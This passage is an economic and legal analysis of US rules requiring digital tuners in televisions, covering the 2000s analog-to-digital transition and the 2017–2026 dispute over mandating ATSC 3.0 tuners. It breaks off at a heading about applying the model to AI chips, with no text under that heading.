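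Starting with big sets also gave manufacturers time to make tuners more cheaply before inexpensive sets needed them. Engineers often describe this process with a learning curve, in which the cost of a product falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. As an illustration, suppose the cost of a tuner starts at $200 and falls by 20 per cent with each doubling. After *d* doublings,

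cost = $200 × 0.8^*d*

The cost reaches $50 when 0.8^*d* is 0.25, which takes about 6.2 doublings of total output, or an increase to about 74 times its starting level (2^6.2). If the industry had made 200,000 tuners at the start, roughly the number sold in 2001, costs would fall as follows.

| Tuners made so far | Cost of the next one |
|---|---|
| 200,000 | $200 |
| 400,000 | $160 |
| 1.6 million | $102 |
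| 6.4 million | $66 |
| 14.8 million | $50 |

At the 2001 sales rate, the industry would have taken 73 years to reach the last row. If all 25 million sets sold each year had included a tuner, it would have taken about seven months. In this example, the first 1.4 million tuners after the start cost about $130 each on average, and the next 13 million about $64. The phase-in put the expensive early tuners in sets whose buyers were already spending a lot.

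The result depends heavily on the rate of learning. If costs fell by 30 per cent with each doubling, output would need to grow only 15-fold to bring the cost down to $50, but at 10 per cent it would need to grow about 9,100-fold. The example also leaves out general progress in chips, which would have made tuners cheaper even without higher sales.

### Forecasts and prices

By 2005 the CEA's forecast that a tuner would add $200 "for the foreseeable future" looked wrong. That May, Zoran, a chip company, told the FCC that its design could add digital reception to a television for $80 to $100 at retail. It expected the figure to drop below $70 by the winter of 2006. The FCC's *Requirements for Digital Television Receiving Capability* (2005) reports these estimates and RCA's announcement of a 27-inch digital set for less than $300, about what an analog set of that size cost in 2002.

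Zoran was promoting its own product, and televisions were getting cheaper for other reasons. Still, its figures fit the manufacturers' 2002 forecasts, including Thomson's forecast that a tuner would cost $75 to $80 to make by 2006. Arthur D. Little, the broadcasters' consultants, predicted $16, which was probably much too low. On the learning curve above, the cost would fall to $16 only after manufacturers had made more than 500 million tuners, equal to twenty years of American sales.

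The price of a converter box puts an upper limit on the cost of adding a digital receiver to a new television in later years, because the box contains a complete receiver as well as a case, a power supply and a remote control that a television already has. By 2008 shops were selling the boxes for roughly $40 to $80. Arthur D. Little had forecast $195 to $218 for 2006, although its figure was for a box that could also receive cable.

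### Half the sets

From July 2004, retailers could order big televisions with or without a digital tuner, and the 50 per cent quota applied only to manufacturers. Panasonic, Philips and Sharp told the FCC that retailers ordered the sets without tuners, partly because they expected those sets to become scarce. Most customers had cable or satellite and chose the cheaper model when the two were otherwise alike.

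CEA, the manufacturers' association, had gone to court to overturn the tuner rule. In November 2004 it and the electronics retailers' association asked the FCC to drop the 50 per cent step for the next group, sets of 25 to 36 inches. In return they offered to put a tuner in every such set by 1 March 2006, four months earlier than the rules required.

The request made commercial sense. A rule covering every set protects a company from rivals selling cheaper sets without the feature, but a 50 per cent rule lets analog sets compete with digital ones. Manufacturers complained that they could not control what retailers bought, although they could set their own prices. Suppose a digital set cost $100 more than the analog version. A company that sold equal numbers of each could raise the analog price by $40 and cut the digital price by $40, which would shrink the gap to $20 without changing its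 revenue. Its competitors could not easily undercut the analog set, because each extra analog set they sold would oblige them to sell another digital one.

Broadcasters opposed the request. They accepted that the 50 per cent step might be inefficient, but argued that it would still put more digital sets in homes than no requirement. They pointed out that about 40 per cent of televisions were sold in the holiday season, and that people who bought an analog set that winter would not buy another soon. They also feared that shops would stock up on analog sets before the full requirement took effect. Public safety agencies, which were waiting for some of the television channels, wanted the FCC to move faster.

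On 9 June 2005 the FCC kept the 50 per cent step and adopted the manufacturers' earlier date for full coverage. It conceded that partial quotas "may have caused some confusion" but did not want eight months, including the holidays and the Super Bowl, to pass with no requirement for mid-size sets. This was probably the right choice given the existing schedule. Companies were already supposed to be ready to put tuners in half of these sets by July, so they could not plausibly claim to be surprised by the step.

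The FCC then proposed to cover all remaining sets by 31 December 2006, when analog broadcasting was due to end. Manufacturers said they needed until March 2007. Small sets used different tuners from large ones, and many were being redesigned with flat screens. According to the summary in the Federal Register (2005), the FCC worried that an earlier date might result in poor products, drive some companies out of the small-set market, or lead them to remove broadcast reception altogether. On 3 November 2005 it set the deadline at 1 March 2007. The extra two months would add relatively few analog sets to the hundreds of millions already in use.

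The same decision extended the rule to sets under 13 inches. Many of these were portable, ran on batteries and had no socket for a converter box, so without digital tuners they would be almost useless once analog broadcasts ended. The FCC also valued them as a source of news in an emergency. The rule now also covered phones that could receive ordinary television broadcasts, but not phones that showed the same programmes over a mobile network.

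### Screens without tuners

Companies could avoid the requirement by selling screens without any broadcast tuner, which the 1962 Act did not cover. Sound & Vision's *Court Upholds DTV Tuner Mandate* noted that the trade called these products "monitors" and that manufacturers could still make them. After the November 2005 changes, TWICE reported that a monitor could still omit the digital tuner as long as it had no analog tuner.

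This exemption limited how early the FCC could set the deadline. If the deadline came before digital tuners were cheap enough, a manufacturer could remove the analog tuner instead of adding a digital one. CEA and the retailers warned of this in 2005, and it was one of the FCC's reasons for not choosing an earlier date. Satellite subscribers did not need a tuner in the television, because the satellite box did all the receiving. But many cable homes still plugged the cable directly into the television and used its analog tuner to change channels. Removing that tuner would have made the set less useful to them, so manufacturers had a reason to keep it and add a digital one.

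### Labels and fines

The tuner deadlines applied to importing sets and shipping them between states, so shops could still sell analog sets already in stock. Buyers often could not tell that these cheaper televisions would soon need a converter box.

In 2002 the FCC declined for the time being to require warning labels on sets that could not receive digital broadcasts. In 2005 it only encouraged shops and manufacturers to use them. In 2007 it required sellers to label analog sets, after concluding that the industry's own efforts had not informed people adequately, as an FCC notice to Sears and Kmart explains. The delay is hard to defend, because a label costs almost nothing and the 50 per cent rule would have had a better chance if customers had known why sets with digital tuners cost more. Sharp doubted that any label could make the difference clear to customers while both kinds of set were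 on sale, but the FCC did not test that view until most of the phase-in was over.

Inspectors visited 2,272 shops and issued 349 citations for missing labels, according to 6abc's *FCC gives fines for digital TV violations*. In April 2008 the FCC announced penalties totaling $3,928,000 against seven retail groups. TV Technology's *FCC Issues $6 Million in DTV Fines* lists $1,096,000 for Sears and Kmart, $992,000 for Wal-Mart and $712,000 for Circuit City, with smaller amounts for Fry's, Target, Best Buy and CompUSA. The retailers TWICE contacted were furious, because several had been working with the government to educate the public about the switch.

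The largest tuner case concerned Syntax-Brillian, an Arizona company that sold flat-screen televisions. Importers had to file a customs declaration for every shipment of such equipment, and the FCC used those declarations to look for analog sets. In January 2007, FCC staff noticed that the company seemed to be importing mid-size televisions without digital tuners. The company's records then showed 28,430 such sets imported after the March 2006 deadline and 43,892 shipped between states, as well as a small number of larger sets.

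In May 2007 the FCC proposed fining Syntax-Brillian $2,899,575. The company replied that it had informed customers of the sets' limits by labelling them "HD-ready". The FCC rejected this defence in its *Forfeiture Order and Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008) because a label did not exempt a television that could receive broadcasts. It cut the fine to $1,266,100 because the company had overstated its shipments between states and because of the number of sets it had imported. The FCC also proposed a separate $11,000 fine because the company had given it incorrect information. Syntax-Brillian filed for bankruptcy in July 2008, so the government probably never collected the full amount.

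The FCC calculated these fines per set, although it normally penalised equipment violations per model. In *Statement of Commissioner Jonathan S. Adelstein*, Adelstein hoped that the new scale would deter others. Syntax-Brillian's proposed fine came to about $40 for each set imported or shipped, or about $66 if every imported set was also among those shipped. Regent, a smaller importer, faced $63,650 for 2,179 sets, according to TV Technology's *Commission warns retailers on DTV labels*, or about $29 each. The FCC later proposed fining Hannspree $12,450 for 249 sets, or $50 each.

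All of these are less than the $75 to $80 that Thomson had expected a tuner to cost a manufacturer in 2006. If Thomson was right, a company could leave out the tuner, get caught and still save money. The fines may have deterred companies anyway, because they came with bad publicity and legal costs, and a large retailer would not want a supplier whose products were illegal to ship. As tuners became cheaper, the same fines became a better deterrent.

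The FCC also took action against some unlikely companies. Its *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2008) proposed a $357,900 fine for Precor, which made exercise machines with built-in screens. Another *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2009) proposed a $175,000 fine for Hauppauge, whose products added television reception to computers. The FCC's list of cases shows that ViewSonic, Sling Media and TTE, which made RCA televisions, settled in September 2008.

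### Little control over reception

The FCC set no standards for how well digital sets received weak signals, such as a limit on noise. In 2002 it rejected broadcasters' request to threaten such standards if the industry did not adopt its own. A set only had to produce a usable picture and sound suited to its screen and speakers, so a small television could show a high-definition programme at ordinary quality. The FCC did extend its older rules on UHF tuning controls and antennas to digital sets.

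The best early evidence is mildly reassuring about whether manufacturers met the rule with the worst tuners they could find, a reasonable fear after the experience with UHF. The FCC's *Study Of Digital Television Field Strength Standards And Testing Procedures* (2005) included tests of digital sets then on sale and found no relationship between a set's price and its ability to receive broadcasts, although the tests took place before the rule reached the cheapest sizes. Poor reception is also more likely to send the owner of a digital set back to the shop, because the picture breaks up or disappears, whereas a weak analog signal gives a snowy picture that an owner may put up with.

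The government was stricter about converter boxes. To qualify for a government coupon, a box had to meet technical standards, including one for sensitivity to weak signals. The 1962 Act limited what the FCC could require of televisions, but the government could decline to subsidise boxes with poor reception.

### The sets already at home

The tuner requirement applied only to new televisions, so it could not help people who kept their old ones. In 2004 Americans bought 17.4 million sets of 25 inches or more and 13.1 million smaller ones. By a rough calculation, if sales had stayed at that level and companies had done the minimum, the rule would have put digital tuners in about 83 million sets by mid-February 2009, before analog broadcasting ended. That is 31 per cent of the 267 million televisions in use in 2001.

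Many of those tuners went to homes that did not need them. If 30 per cent of the new sets used an antenna, the same share as among existing sets, the rule put digital tuners in about 25 million televisions that depended on broadcasts. The true figure was probably lower, because people tend to put a new television in the living room, where the cable or satellite connection is, and move the old one to a bedroom. Homes that relied entirely on an antenna were also poorer on average and may have replaced their sets less often.

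By mid-2005 Congress was debating whether to drop the 15 per cent test for unready homes and set a fixed date instead. A bill introduced by Senator John McCain would have ended analog broadcasting on 31 December 2008. The Congressional Research Service identified the main difficulty as the millions of homes whose old sets would need a converter box.

Congress set 17 February 2009 as the end date for full-power analog broadcasts, in a law that President George W. Bush signed in February 2006, and provided up to $1.5 billion to help people buy converter boxes. Households that did nothing would now lose their picture rather than delay the switch.

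### Coupons and a four-month delay

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, ran a coupon programme for converter boxes. From January 2008 any household could ask for two coupons, each worth $40 towards an approved box. A coupon expired 90 days after the government mailed it, and a household could not use both on the same box. The first part of the money was open to all households, including cable subscribers with an old set in another room. The rest was reserved for homes without cable or satellite.

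A coupon cut the price of a $60 converter box to $20, so households still had some reason to request coupons only for boxes they would use. Even so, almost half of the roughly 64 million coupons the government mailed went unused. People redeemed about 34 million, worth up to about $1.4 billion.

The agency had to reserve $40 for every coupon it mailed until someone used it or it expired. In early January 2009, six weeks before analog broadcasts were due to end, it reached its spending limit and put new requests on a waiting list. Much of the money was reserved for coupons that nobody would redeem, while people who wanted a box could not get help to buy one.

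Congress responded by moving the shut-off to 12 June 2009 and providing another $650 million. Stations could still switch earlier if the FCC allowed it, and more than a third had ended their analog broadcasts by the original date.

Nielsen estimated in mid-February that more than 5 million homes, about 4.4 per cent of those with television, were completely unready, meaning they had no cable or satellite service and no set that could show digital broadcasts. A few days before the new date in June, the estimate had fallen to about 2.8 million homes, or 2.5 per cent. The delay therefore gave more than 2 million homes time to prepare, but many stations had to keep paying for two transmitters, and the companies that had bought the old channels had to wait for them. The FCC had auctioned most of those channels in early 2008 for about $19 billion.

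These percentages understate the disruption, because a home counted as ready if just one of its sets could still receive programmes. They also overstate how many people were caught unaware, since some households had a converter box but had not yet connected it, and others were in no hurry to replace an old set they rarely watched.

### How much the tuner rule contributed

The fixed date did the most to end analog broadcasting. It set when the channels would become available and gave households, shops and stations a reason to act. Without it, the tuner rule could only have reduced the number of unready homes gradually, as people replaced their televisions.

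The coupons probably helped homes that used an antenna more than the tuner rule did. People bought about 34 million converter boxes with coupons, while the rule put tuners in perhaps 25 million new sets that relied on broadcasts. The coupons were also better targeted, since few people would connect a converter box to a television that did not need one. At an average of $50 each, tuners for the 83 million sets in the earlier calculation would have cost buyers about $4.2 billion, or $165 for each set that used an antenna. A $60 converter box would have worked just as well for an analog set, except that it did not provide high definition. This comparison slightly understates the value of the tuners, because they let cable subscribers cancel their service years later and still watch local stations.

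Some of those 83 million sets would have had a digital tuner even without the rule. Once Congress had fixed the date, shops could hardly recommend an analog set to a customer with an antenna. Britain never required digital tuners in new televisions, yet it ended analog broadcasting region by region between 2008 and 2012, with cheap converter boxes and special help for older and disabled people. So a switch could succeed without such a rule, although British viewers had more reason to buy a box because it gave them many extra free channels.

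The rule probably mattered most before 2006, when the shut-off was still uncertain and few buyers would have paid for a tuner. It required manufacturers to order digital receivers in large numbers, and the same components could go into converter boxes. Zoran's design could be used in either a television or a box. If a box had still cost $200 in 2008, a $40 coupon would have left a poor household to pay $160. Falling chip prices would have closed much of that gap without the rule, and even Arthur D. Little had expected a mandate to make boxes only about $23 cheaper by 2006. On that estimate, the savings on 34 million boxes would have been about $780 million, well short of what the tuners cost.

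## The dispute over requiring ATSC 3.0 tuners, 2017–2026

In November 2017, eight years after analog broadcasting ended, the FCC let stations begin replacing the first digital standard with ATSC 3.0, which broadcasters market as NextGen TV. The FCC left the change to the market and did not require new televisions to receive the signals. Broadcasters now want the FCC to use the 1962 Act again to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every set.

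According to the FCC's *Fifth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025), ATSC 3.0 could give viewers sharper pictures, better sound, reception on mobile screens, and emergency alerts that target a particular community and can wake a sleeping device. The standard also sends everything in the format the internet uses, so stations can sell spare capacity for carrying other data. Gray, a large station owner, cited a forecast that this business could bring in $8.7 billion a year, about a fifth of station revenue by 2029.

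Digital sets built for ATSC 1.0 cannot receive ATSC 3.0 broadcasts. ATSC 1.0 sends data as one fast signal with eight levels. ATSC 3.0 divides the data among thousands of narrow carriers, each changing far more slowly, so echoes from hills and buildings do less damage. It also uses different error correction and newer compression. The demodulator in an older set is a circuit built for the eight-level signal, so reception fails at the first step, and a software update cannot fix it.

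### Two standards, one set of channels

In the 1990s the government lent each station a second channel for its digital broadcasts, but it provided no extra channel for ATSC 3.0. A transmitter cannot send both standards on the same channel at once, but the FCC required full-power stations that adopted ATSC 3.0 to keep broadcasting their main programme in ATSC 1.0 as well, a practice called simulcasting.

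Stations solved this by sharing channels. One station in a city, known in the trade as a "lighthouse", converts to ATSC 3.0 and carries its competitors' new signals as well as its own, while a competitor carries the lighthouse's old signal. If five stations share a lighthouse equally, each gets a fifth of a channel for a service meant to fill a whole channel. A second rule, due to expire in July 2027, requires the main programme to be "substantially similar" in both standards, apart from certain enhancements. Someone who buys a capable set therefore sees mostly the same programmes as before, with few of the promised improvements.

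By October 2025, stations had launched ATSC 3.0 in more than 80 markets that together held over 70 per cent of the population, but they had added only seven of those markets since January 2024. The FCC knew of no cable or satellite company that carried the new signals.

The National Association of Broadcasters (NAB) calls this a "cycle of hesitation", in which manufacturers wait for demand, viewers wait for something new to watch, and stations cannot offer it until they stop simulcasting. The UHF deadlock was similar, but a new UHF station took nothing away from people with VHF-only sets, whereas stations can give ATSC 3.0 more capacity only by taking it from the service that most homes use.

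### From the petition to December 2026

Broadcasters and manufacturers began as allies. In 2016 broadcasters and the manufacturers' group, by then called the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), jointly asked the FCC to allow ATSC 3.0 "without mandatory timelines for either broadcasters or receiver manufacturers". In 2017, according to Communications Daily (2025), NAB and CTA both opposed a tuner mandate as counterproductive.

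NAB changed its position in a petition of 26 February 2025. It asked the FCC to end full-power ATSC 1.0 broadcasts in the 55 largest markets in February 2028 and everywhere else in February 2030. It also asked the FCC to require an ATSC 3.0 tuner in every new television and to ensure that viewers can reach broadcast channels in no more steps than any other video on the set.

In October 2025 the FCC proposed a looser plan that would end the simulcast requirement and let each station decide when to drop ATSC 1.0. It proposed neither of NAB's dates, and it asked for comments on a tuner rule without proposing one. It also asked whether stations should have to wait until a certain share of local viewers had capable equipment, similar to the 15 per cent test in the previous transition.

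The consumer group Public Knowledge (2026) and its allies also objected to this plan, arguing that station-by-station cut-offs would be unpredictable for viewers. CTA argued in *Comments of Consumer Technology Association* (2026) that ending the simulcasting requirement immediately would amount to a tuner mandate, because people who relied on an antenna would have to buy new equipment anyway. NAB replied in February 2026 that the voluntary approach had "reached the limits of what it can accomplish", according to TV Tech's *NAB Says NextGen TV Rollout Threatened by `Uncertainty’, `Half-Measures’*. In March, 91 members of the House of Representatives urged the FCC to set a firm date, as TV Tech's *91 Members of Congress Urge FCC* reported.

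A rival technology then complicated the choice. In August, *LPTV Advocates Petition FCC for Voluntary 5G Broadcasts* (Butts, 2026) reported that supporters of low-power stations wanted permission to broadcast with a standard based on 5G, the mobile-phone technology. By autumn, TV Tech's *LPTV Advocates Continue to Push for Voluntary 1.0 Shutdown* called it "highly unlikely" that NAB's dates would hold.

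As of early December 2026, the FCC had adopted neither a tuner rule nor a date for ending ATSC 1.0. Tayloe and Daneman (2026), in *Carr*, report that FCC chairman Brendan Carr told a conference on 2 December that the agency wasn't "all in" on ATSC 3.0. The other possibilities he named were 5G broadcasting, an auction of broadcasters' spectrum, and doing nothing. He expected the FCC to consider in 2027 what to do with that spectrum.

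### How many people use an antenna?

CTA mainly objects that most buyers would pay for a tuner they never use. It cites Nielsen data showing that just over 18 per cent of television homes have at least one set able to receive broadcasts over the air. CTA's own survey found that about 8 per cent of people who watch video rely on an antenna alone. By contrast, TV Tech's *White Paper Details the Critical Role Affordable Converters Play* cites an industry group's figure that 19 per cent of homes rely exclusively on over-the-air reception, rising to almost 35 per cent in the Albuquerque–Santa Fe market.

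Some of this disagreement comes from different definitions. Many homes with an antenna also subscribe to streaming services. A survey covering all video will not count them as relying on an antenna alone, but one covering only television channels may. The count that includes these homes is the relevant one for a tuner rule, because a family that streams films may still use the antenna for local news.

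Broadcasters cite the 14 million televisions with ATSC 3.0 tuners that Americans had bought by the end of 2024. Those sets could have reached at most about 11 per cent of the country's 125 million television households. If only 18 per cent of the sets were used with an antenna, about 2.5 million were receiving broadcasts over the air. Weigel, a broadcaster that opposes the mandate, estimated that about 6 per cent of all televisions in American homes had the tuner.

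### What the $80 price gap measures

CTA's evidence on cost comes from a search of one national retailer in March 2025. The search turned up eight broadly similar 55-inch sets. Five could receive only ATSC 1.0 and cost $676 on average, while the three that could receive both standards averaged $833. CTA then removed the two most expensive sets, which lowered the averages to $520 and $600. The FCC quoted the resulting $80 gap in its notice.

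The averages imply that the two removed sets each cost about $1,300. In one group, five sets averaging $676 come to $3,380, and the four that remained came to $2,080. In the other, three sets averaging $833 come to $2,499, and the two that remained came to $1,200. At the top of CTA's sample, then, a television with ATSC 3.0 cost no more than one without it.

The $80 gap is based on only two sets capable of receiving ATSC 3.0. If one of them had been $100 cheaper, the gap would have been $30. The sets may also have differed in other features that affect price, such as brightness or processing power, and CTA itself says that the cheapest new televisions usually have only ATSC 1.0. A better test would compare the same model with and without the tuner, or add up the cost of the extra parts.

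CTA lists those parts, which include a new demodulator chip, a more powerful processor, extra software, testing, and patent licences, but does not price them. It argues that larger volumes would spread the fixed costs but would not narrow the gap much. Its 2002 forecast that a digital tuner would stay at $200 was badly wrong, which is a reason to doubt this argument. But a patent fee charged on every set does not fall as output grows, so a larger part of the cost may persist this time. The true figure is probably below $80, but CTA's survey cannot establish it.

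Putting even a cheap tuner in every set might cost more than supplying converter boxes to the people who need them. Suppose a box costs $60 and 18 of every 100 new sets will use an antenna. Boxes for those 18 would cost $1,080, so putting a tuner in all 100 is cheaper only if it adds less than $10.80 to each. But the tuner also has some value to other buyers, who might give up cable one day. And CTA reports that homes with an antenna and no video-on-demand service have a median income of about $24,000, so asking them to buy their own boxes would put the cost on low-income households.

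### Twelve months or thirty-six

NAB wants the tuner rule to take effect 12 months after the FCC adopts it. CTA opposes any rule but says manufacturers would need at least 36 months to redesign, license, test and distribute hundreds of models. Manufacturers had 17 months to comply with the UHF rule. They had 23 months before the digital rule's first deadline and almost five years before it covered the smallest sets. Three years looks long for large televisions, since manufacturers already sell dozens of ATSC 3.0 models, but one year looks short for the cheapest sets. The FCC has asked whether to start with large screens, as it did with the digital rule.

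Neither schedule fits well with the dates in NAB's petition. As an illustration, assume that the FCC had issued an order in February 2027 and that 15 per cent of homes had a capable set a year later. CTA expects more than half of new sets to include the tuner by 2028 without any rule, so the illustration starts from half. If penetration grew at 13 per cent a year with a tuner in every new set, the rate seen with UHF, and at half that rate with a tuner in half of them, it would rise as follows.

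| February of | No rule | Rule after 12 months | Rule after 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 2030 | 26% | 36% | 26% |
| 2032 | 35% | 51% | 44% |
| 2035 | 47% | 68% | 63% |

With the faster rule, 64 per cent of homes would still lack a television that could receive ATSC 3.0 when the last full-power ATSC 1.0 broadcasts ended in 2030. If 18 per cent of those homes used an antenna, nearly 12 per cent of all television homes would need a converter box. The rule would have reduced that share by only about two percentage points. On CTA's schedule, the rule would not begin until the month of the final shut-off. People may replace televisions faster than they did in the 1960s, but not fast enough for a tuner rule to equip most homes by 2030.

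Cheap converter boxes therefore matter more to NAB's timetable than the rule does. Pearl TV, a group of large station owners, is working with several manufacturers on low-cost boxes that they plan to unveil in early 2027, according to TV Tech's *Pearl TV Issues Progress Report on Low-Cost 3.0 Converters*.

### Choosing a date that people believe

Broadcasters have increasingly emphasized the shut-off date. At the December 2026 conference, Gray's Rob Folliard said that without one it was hard to get manufacturers to commit to ATSC 3.0 equipment. *Edward Czarnecki Uses Game Theory to Assess ATSC 3.0 Transition Policies* (Winslow, 2026) describes a comparison of three policies: no required date, a nearer target date and a later one.

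Game theory suits the problem because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose a tuner adds $20 to the cost of a set, and a company expects to lose $50 in returns and future sales on each set sold without one if ATSC 1.0 ends soon after the purchase. Adding the tuner pays only if the company thinks the chance of such an early end is more than 40 per cent. With no end date set, the company thinks an early end is unlikely, so it omits the tuner. Few homes can then receive ATSC 3.0, so stations keep ATSC 1.0 on the air, as the company expected.

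A near date would affect companies' decisions about every set on sale, but only if they thought the government would keep to it. They have reason to doubt that, because Congress postponed the analog shut-off in 2009 even though only a small share of homes were unready. A distant date is easier to believe but has less effect on what companies sell now, since many of today's sets will have worn out by then. The best choice would be the earliest date that manufacturers expect the FCC to enforce. February 2028 was probably too early for manufacturers to expect enforcement, even when NAB proposed it.

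The tuner rule would matter less if there were a believable date for ending ATSC 1.0 broadcasts. Shops would not want to sell televisions that would soon lose their local channels, so manufacturers would have a commercial reason to add the tuner. Without a date, a tuner rule would make buyers pay for equipment while stations stayed on their shared channels.

CTA's chief executive, Gary Shapiro, also argues that a mandate discourages companies from promoting a feature, because none of them can advertise something its competitors lack. This is a fair point about ATSC 3.0, which few people have heard of. CTA's *Reply Comments of Consumer Technology Association* reports a survey in which only 22 per cent of adults had seen the NextGen TV logo. But ATSC 3.0 tuners have been voluntary since the first sets appeared, so manufacturers have had a reason to promote them, and most people still don't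 recognise the logo.

### Patents

Manufacturers in 1962 worried mainly about the cost of the UHF tuner. With ATSC 3.0, they also face claims from companies that own patents on parts of the standard. In 2023, a Texas jury found that LG had infringed patents belonging to Constellation Designs. LG then told the FCC that it would leave ATSC 3.0 out of its 2024 American televisions.

The FCC noted that patent owners have promised to license ATSC 3.0 technology on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. But such a promise binds only the companies that make it, and they can still disagree with manufacturers about what is reasonable.

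A mandate would strengthen the patent owners' bargaining position. Suppose a manufacturer earns $30 on each television before patent royalties, including $5 from the ATSC 3.0 tuner. If patent owners together demand $12 a set, the company can drop the tuner, as LG did. Once the tuner is compulsory, dropping it would mean losing the whole $30, so the company would be better off paying $12, or even $25. Its only alternative would be to sell a screen with no broadcast tuner, which the 1962 Act does not cover. The more buyers would accept such a screen, the less the patent owners could charge.

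The fees are negotiable, at least for some products. Pearl TV announced in October 2026 that several patent owners and technology licensors had agreed to special terms for qualifying converter boxes, and it was still negotiating with others. Those terms do not apply to televisions, so they would not solve the fee problem for a company facing a tuner rule.

### Encrypted free television

Some stations now encrypt their ATSC 3.0 signals, although they do not charge viewers for them. A receiver needs a digital key to show the picture. The ATSC 3.0 Security Authority (A3SA), a private body created by the main networks and large station groups, runs the system using technology from Google. A3SA argues that encryption protects programmes from piracy and lets broadcasters earn money in new ways.

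A television can therefore contain an ATSC 3.0 tuner and still fail to show an ATSC 3.0 channel. SiliconDust has sold the HDHomeRun, the first ATSC 3.0 receiver box on the market, since 2020. The box cannot decode encrypted channels because the company has not obtained the necessary approvals. A lawyer for Pearl TV blamed a missing Google licence and a chip from a subsidiary of Huawei, the Chinese company that the FCC treats as a security threat. SiliconDust replied that A3SA had invented the requirements after SiliconDust completed its certification. Thousands of people, many of them early buyers of ATSC 3.0 equipment, have written to the FCC to oppose encryption.

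Even the NextGen TV logo does not guarantee that a device can show encrypted channels, because A3SA runs a separate approval programme. A3SA's current rules let viewers record programmes, keep copies and skip advertisements, but only while the station also broadcasts in ATSC 1.0. These protections would lapse at the end of the transition unless A3SA extended them or the FCC imposed its own. NAB has said it would not object to FCC rules on the subject.

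A3SA also administers the certificates that stations use to prove their signals are genuine. Receivers may eventually stop showing signals that lack a certificate, or may display an error message instead. Signing a signal costs about $1,000 a year, and a group representing low-power stations fears that some of them could not afford it. Weigel has also claimed that ATSC 3.0 threatens emergency alerts. A3SA attributes the problem to how two devices handle encryption, according to *A3SA Disputes Weigel Assertions that NextGen TV Threatens EAS* (Winslow, 2026).

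This makes a tuner rule hard to write. If the FCC required only an ATSC 3.0 tuner, buyers could find some local channels blank. If it also required every set to decode encrypted signals, no company could legally sell a television with a broadcast tuner unless A3SA approved it. Public Knowledge and other consumer groups warned the FCC that it would "effectively outsource the operability of broadcast reception to a private entity". The FCC could avoid both problems by forbidding encryption on free channels or requiring an open method that any manufacturer could use, if it has the authority to do either.

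Encryption could weaken the legal case for the mandate. The 1962 Act covers frequencies that the FCC has allocated to "television broadcasting", and in 1987 the FCC decided that subscription television was not broadcasting. It counted encryption that made a programme unusable without a decoder as one sign of this. The FCC has asked whether encrypted ATSC 3.0 channels still qualify as broadcasting. They probably do, since anyone with an approved set can watch them without a contract, but by encrypting them broadcasters have made their request for a mandate easier to challenge.

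### Does the 1962 Act still reach this far?

The D.C. Circuit upheld the digital tuner rule in 2003, when *Chevron* deference still applied. The Supreme Court ended that deference in *Loper Bright* (2024) and told judges to decide for themselves what a law means, but said that earlier decisions based on deference remained good law. An ATSC 3.0 rule would be a new order, but the main legal question would again be whether a set that can select a channel but not decode its signal is "adequately receiving" it. The D.C. Circuit thought the plain words of the Act favoured the FCC, so its reasoning should still hold.

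CTA could challenge a tuner mandate in the Fourth Circuit, where judges would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's 2003 decision. A party challenging an FCC order can generally choose between the D.C. Circuit and the federal appeals court for the region where it has its main office, and CTA's is in Virginia, which belongs to the Fourth Circuit.

CTA also contends that NAB's "sweeping and immediate" mandate is a major question for Congress. It cites *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), in which the Supreme Court said that Congress must speak clearly if it wants an agency to make decisions of vast economic and political significance. Adding tuners to 15 million sets a year that would otherwise lack them would be expensive, at $1.2 billion using CTA's own figure of $80 per set. But applied to the tuner alone, CTA's argument is weak, because the 1962 Act expressly gives the FCC "authority to require"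 sets to receive television channels, and the agency has used that authority for more than sixty years.

The argument is stronger against a compulsory end to ATSC 1.0. Congress itself fixed the date for ending analog broadcasts, then postponed it and paid for converter boxes. The 1962 Act covers receivers and does not govern when stations must change standards, so the FCC would have to rely on its general powers over broadcasters. A court might uphold the tuner rule even if it rejected the shut-off date.

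NAB's proposal on menus and remote controls has the weakest legal basis. According to NewscastStudio's *NAB pushes FCC for date-certain end to ATSC 1.0* (2026), NAB reads "adequately receiving" to include viewers' ability to find broadcast television on the set. But "adequately" entered the Act after Minow promised to regulate sets with restraint, and the D.C. Circuit later refused to let the FCC control what a television did with a programme after receiving it. CTA cites both *Loper Bright* and *West Virginia* against this proposal, and the two cases help CTA more here than against NAB's other proposals.

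Under the existing tuner rule, any format that the FCC adds to the main broadcasting standard becomes compulsory in new sets unless the agency makes an exception, as it did for ATSC 3.0 in 2017. In its 2025 notice, the FCC proposed letting some ATSC 1.0 stations use MPEG-4, a more efficient form of compression, which every new set would then have to decode. The FCC believes that virtually all new sets already can. CTA answers that a television that can decode MPEG-4 from the internet may not be able to decode it through its tuner, and that adding this ability could require more memory.

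### The rule already on the books

NAB told the FCC in June 2025 that it wanted to "shift the existing 1.0 requirement to a 3.0 requirement", not add a tuner requirement. But the new requirement would replace the old one only at the end of the transition. Until then, a television would need both tuners to receive every local station. NAB would drop the older requirement once all full-power and Class A stations (a protected group of low-power stations) had left ATSC 1.0. The country has about 1,760 other low-power stations, and their trade association opposes any deadline for them to switch. A television with only an ATSC 3.0 tuner could not receive the stations still using ATSC 1.0.

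Harold Furchtgott-Roth, an economist and former FCC commissioner, goes further than CTA and argues that even the ATSC 1.0 rule has outlived its purpose. The FCC adopted the rule to help phase out analog broadcasting, which ended in 2009. Most homes no longer use an antenna, and manufacturers would have good reason to keep including tuners for those that do, even without the rule. If a mandate can last long after it has served its purpose, the FCC should hesitate before imposing another.

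Repealing the rule would probably save buyers little today. Tuner chips are cheap after two decades of mass production, and companies can already avoid them by selling screens without tuners. Ordinary televisions still include one, which suggests that the rule forces few companies to include a tuner they would rather omit. Repeal could still hurt people who buy the cheapest sets, because saving a few dollars matters most to the manufacturers of those sets and their buyers are more likely to need free television.

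The case for an expiry date is stronger than the case for immediate repeal. A tuner rule is most useful while people are replacing their old sets, and it becomes harder to justify as more people watch television in other ways. The 1962 Act sets no date for reviewing or ending such a rule, so the FCC would have to include one in any ATSC 3.0 order.

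## Applying the receiver model to AI chips

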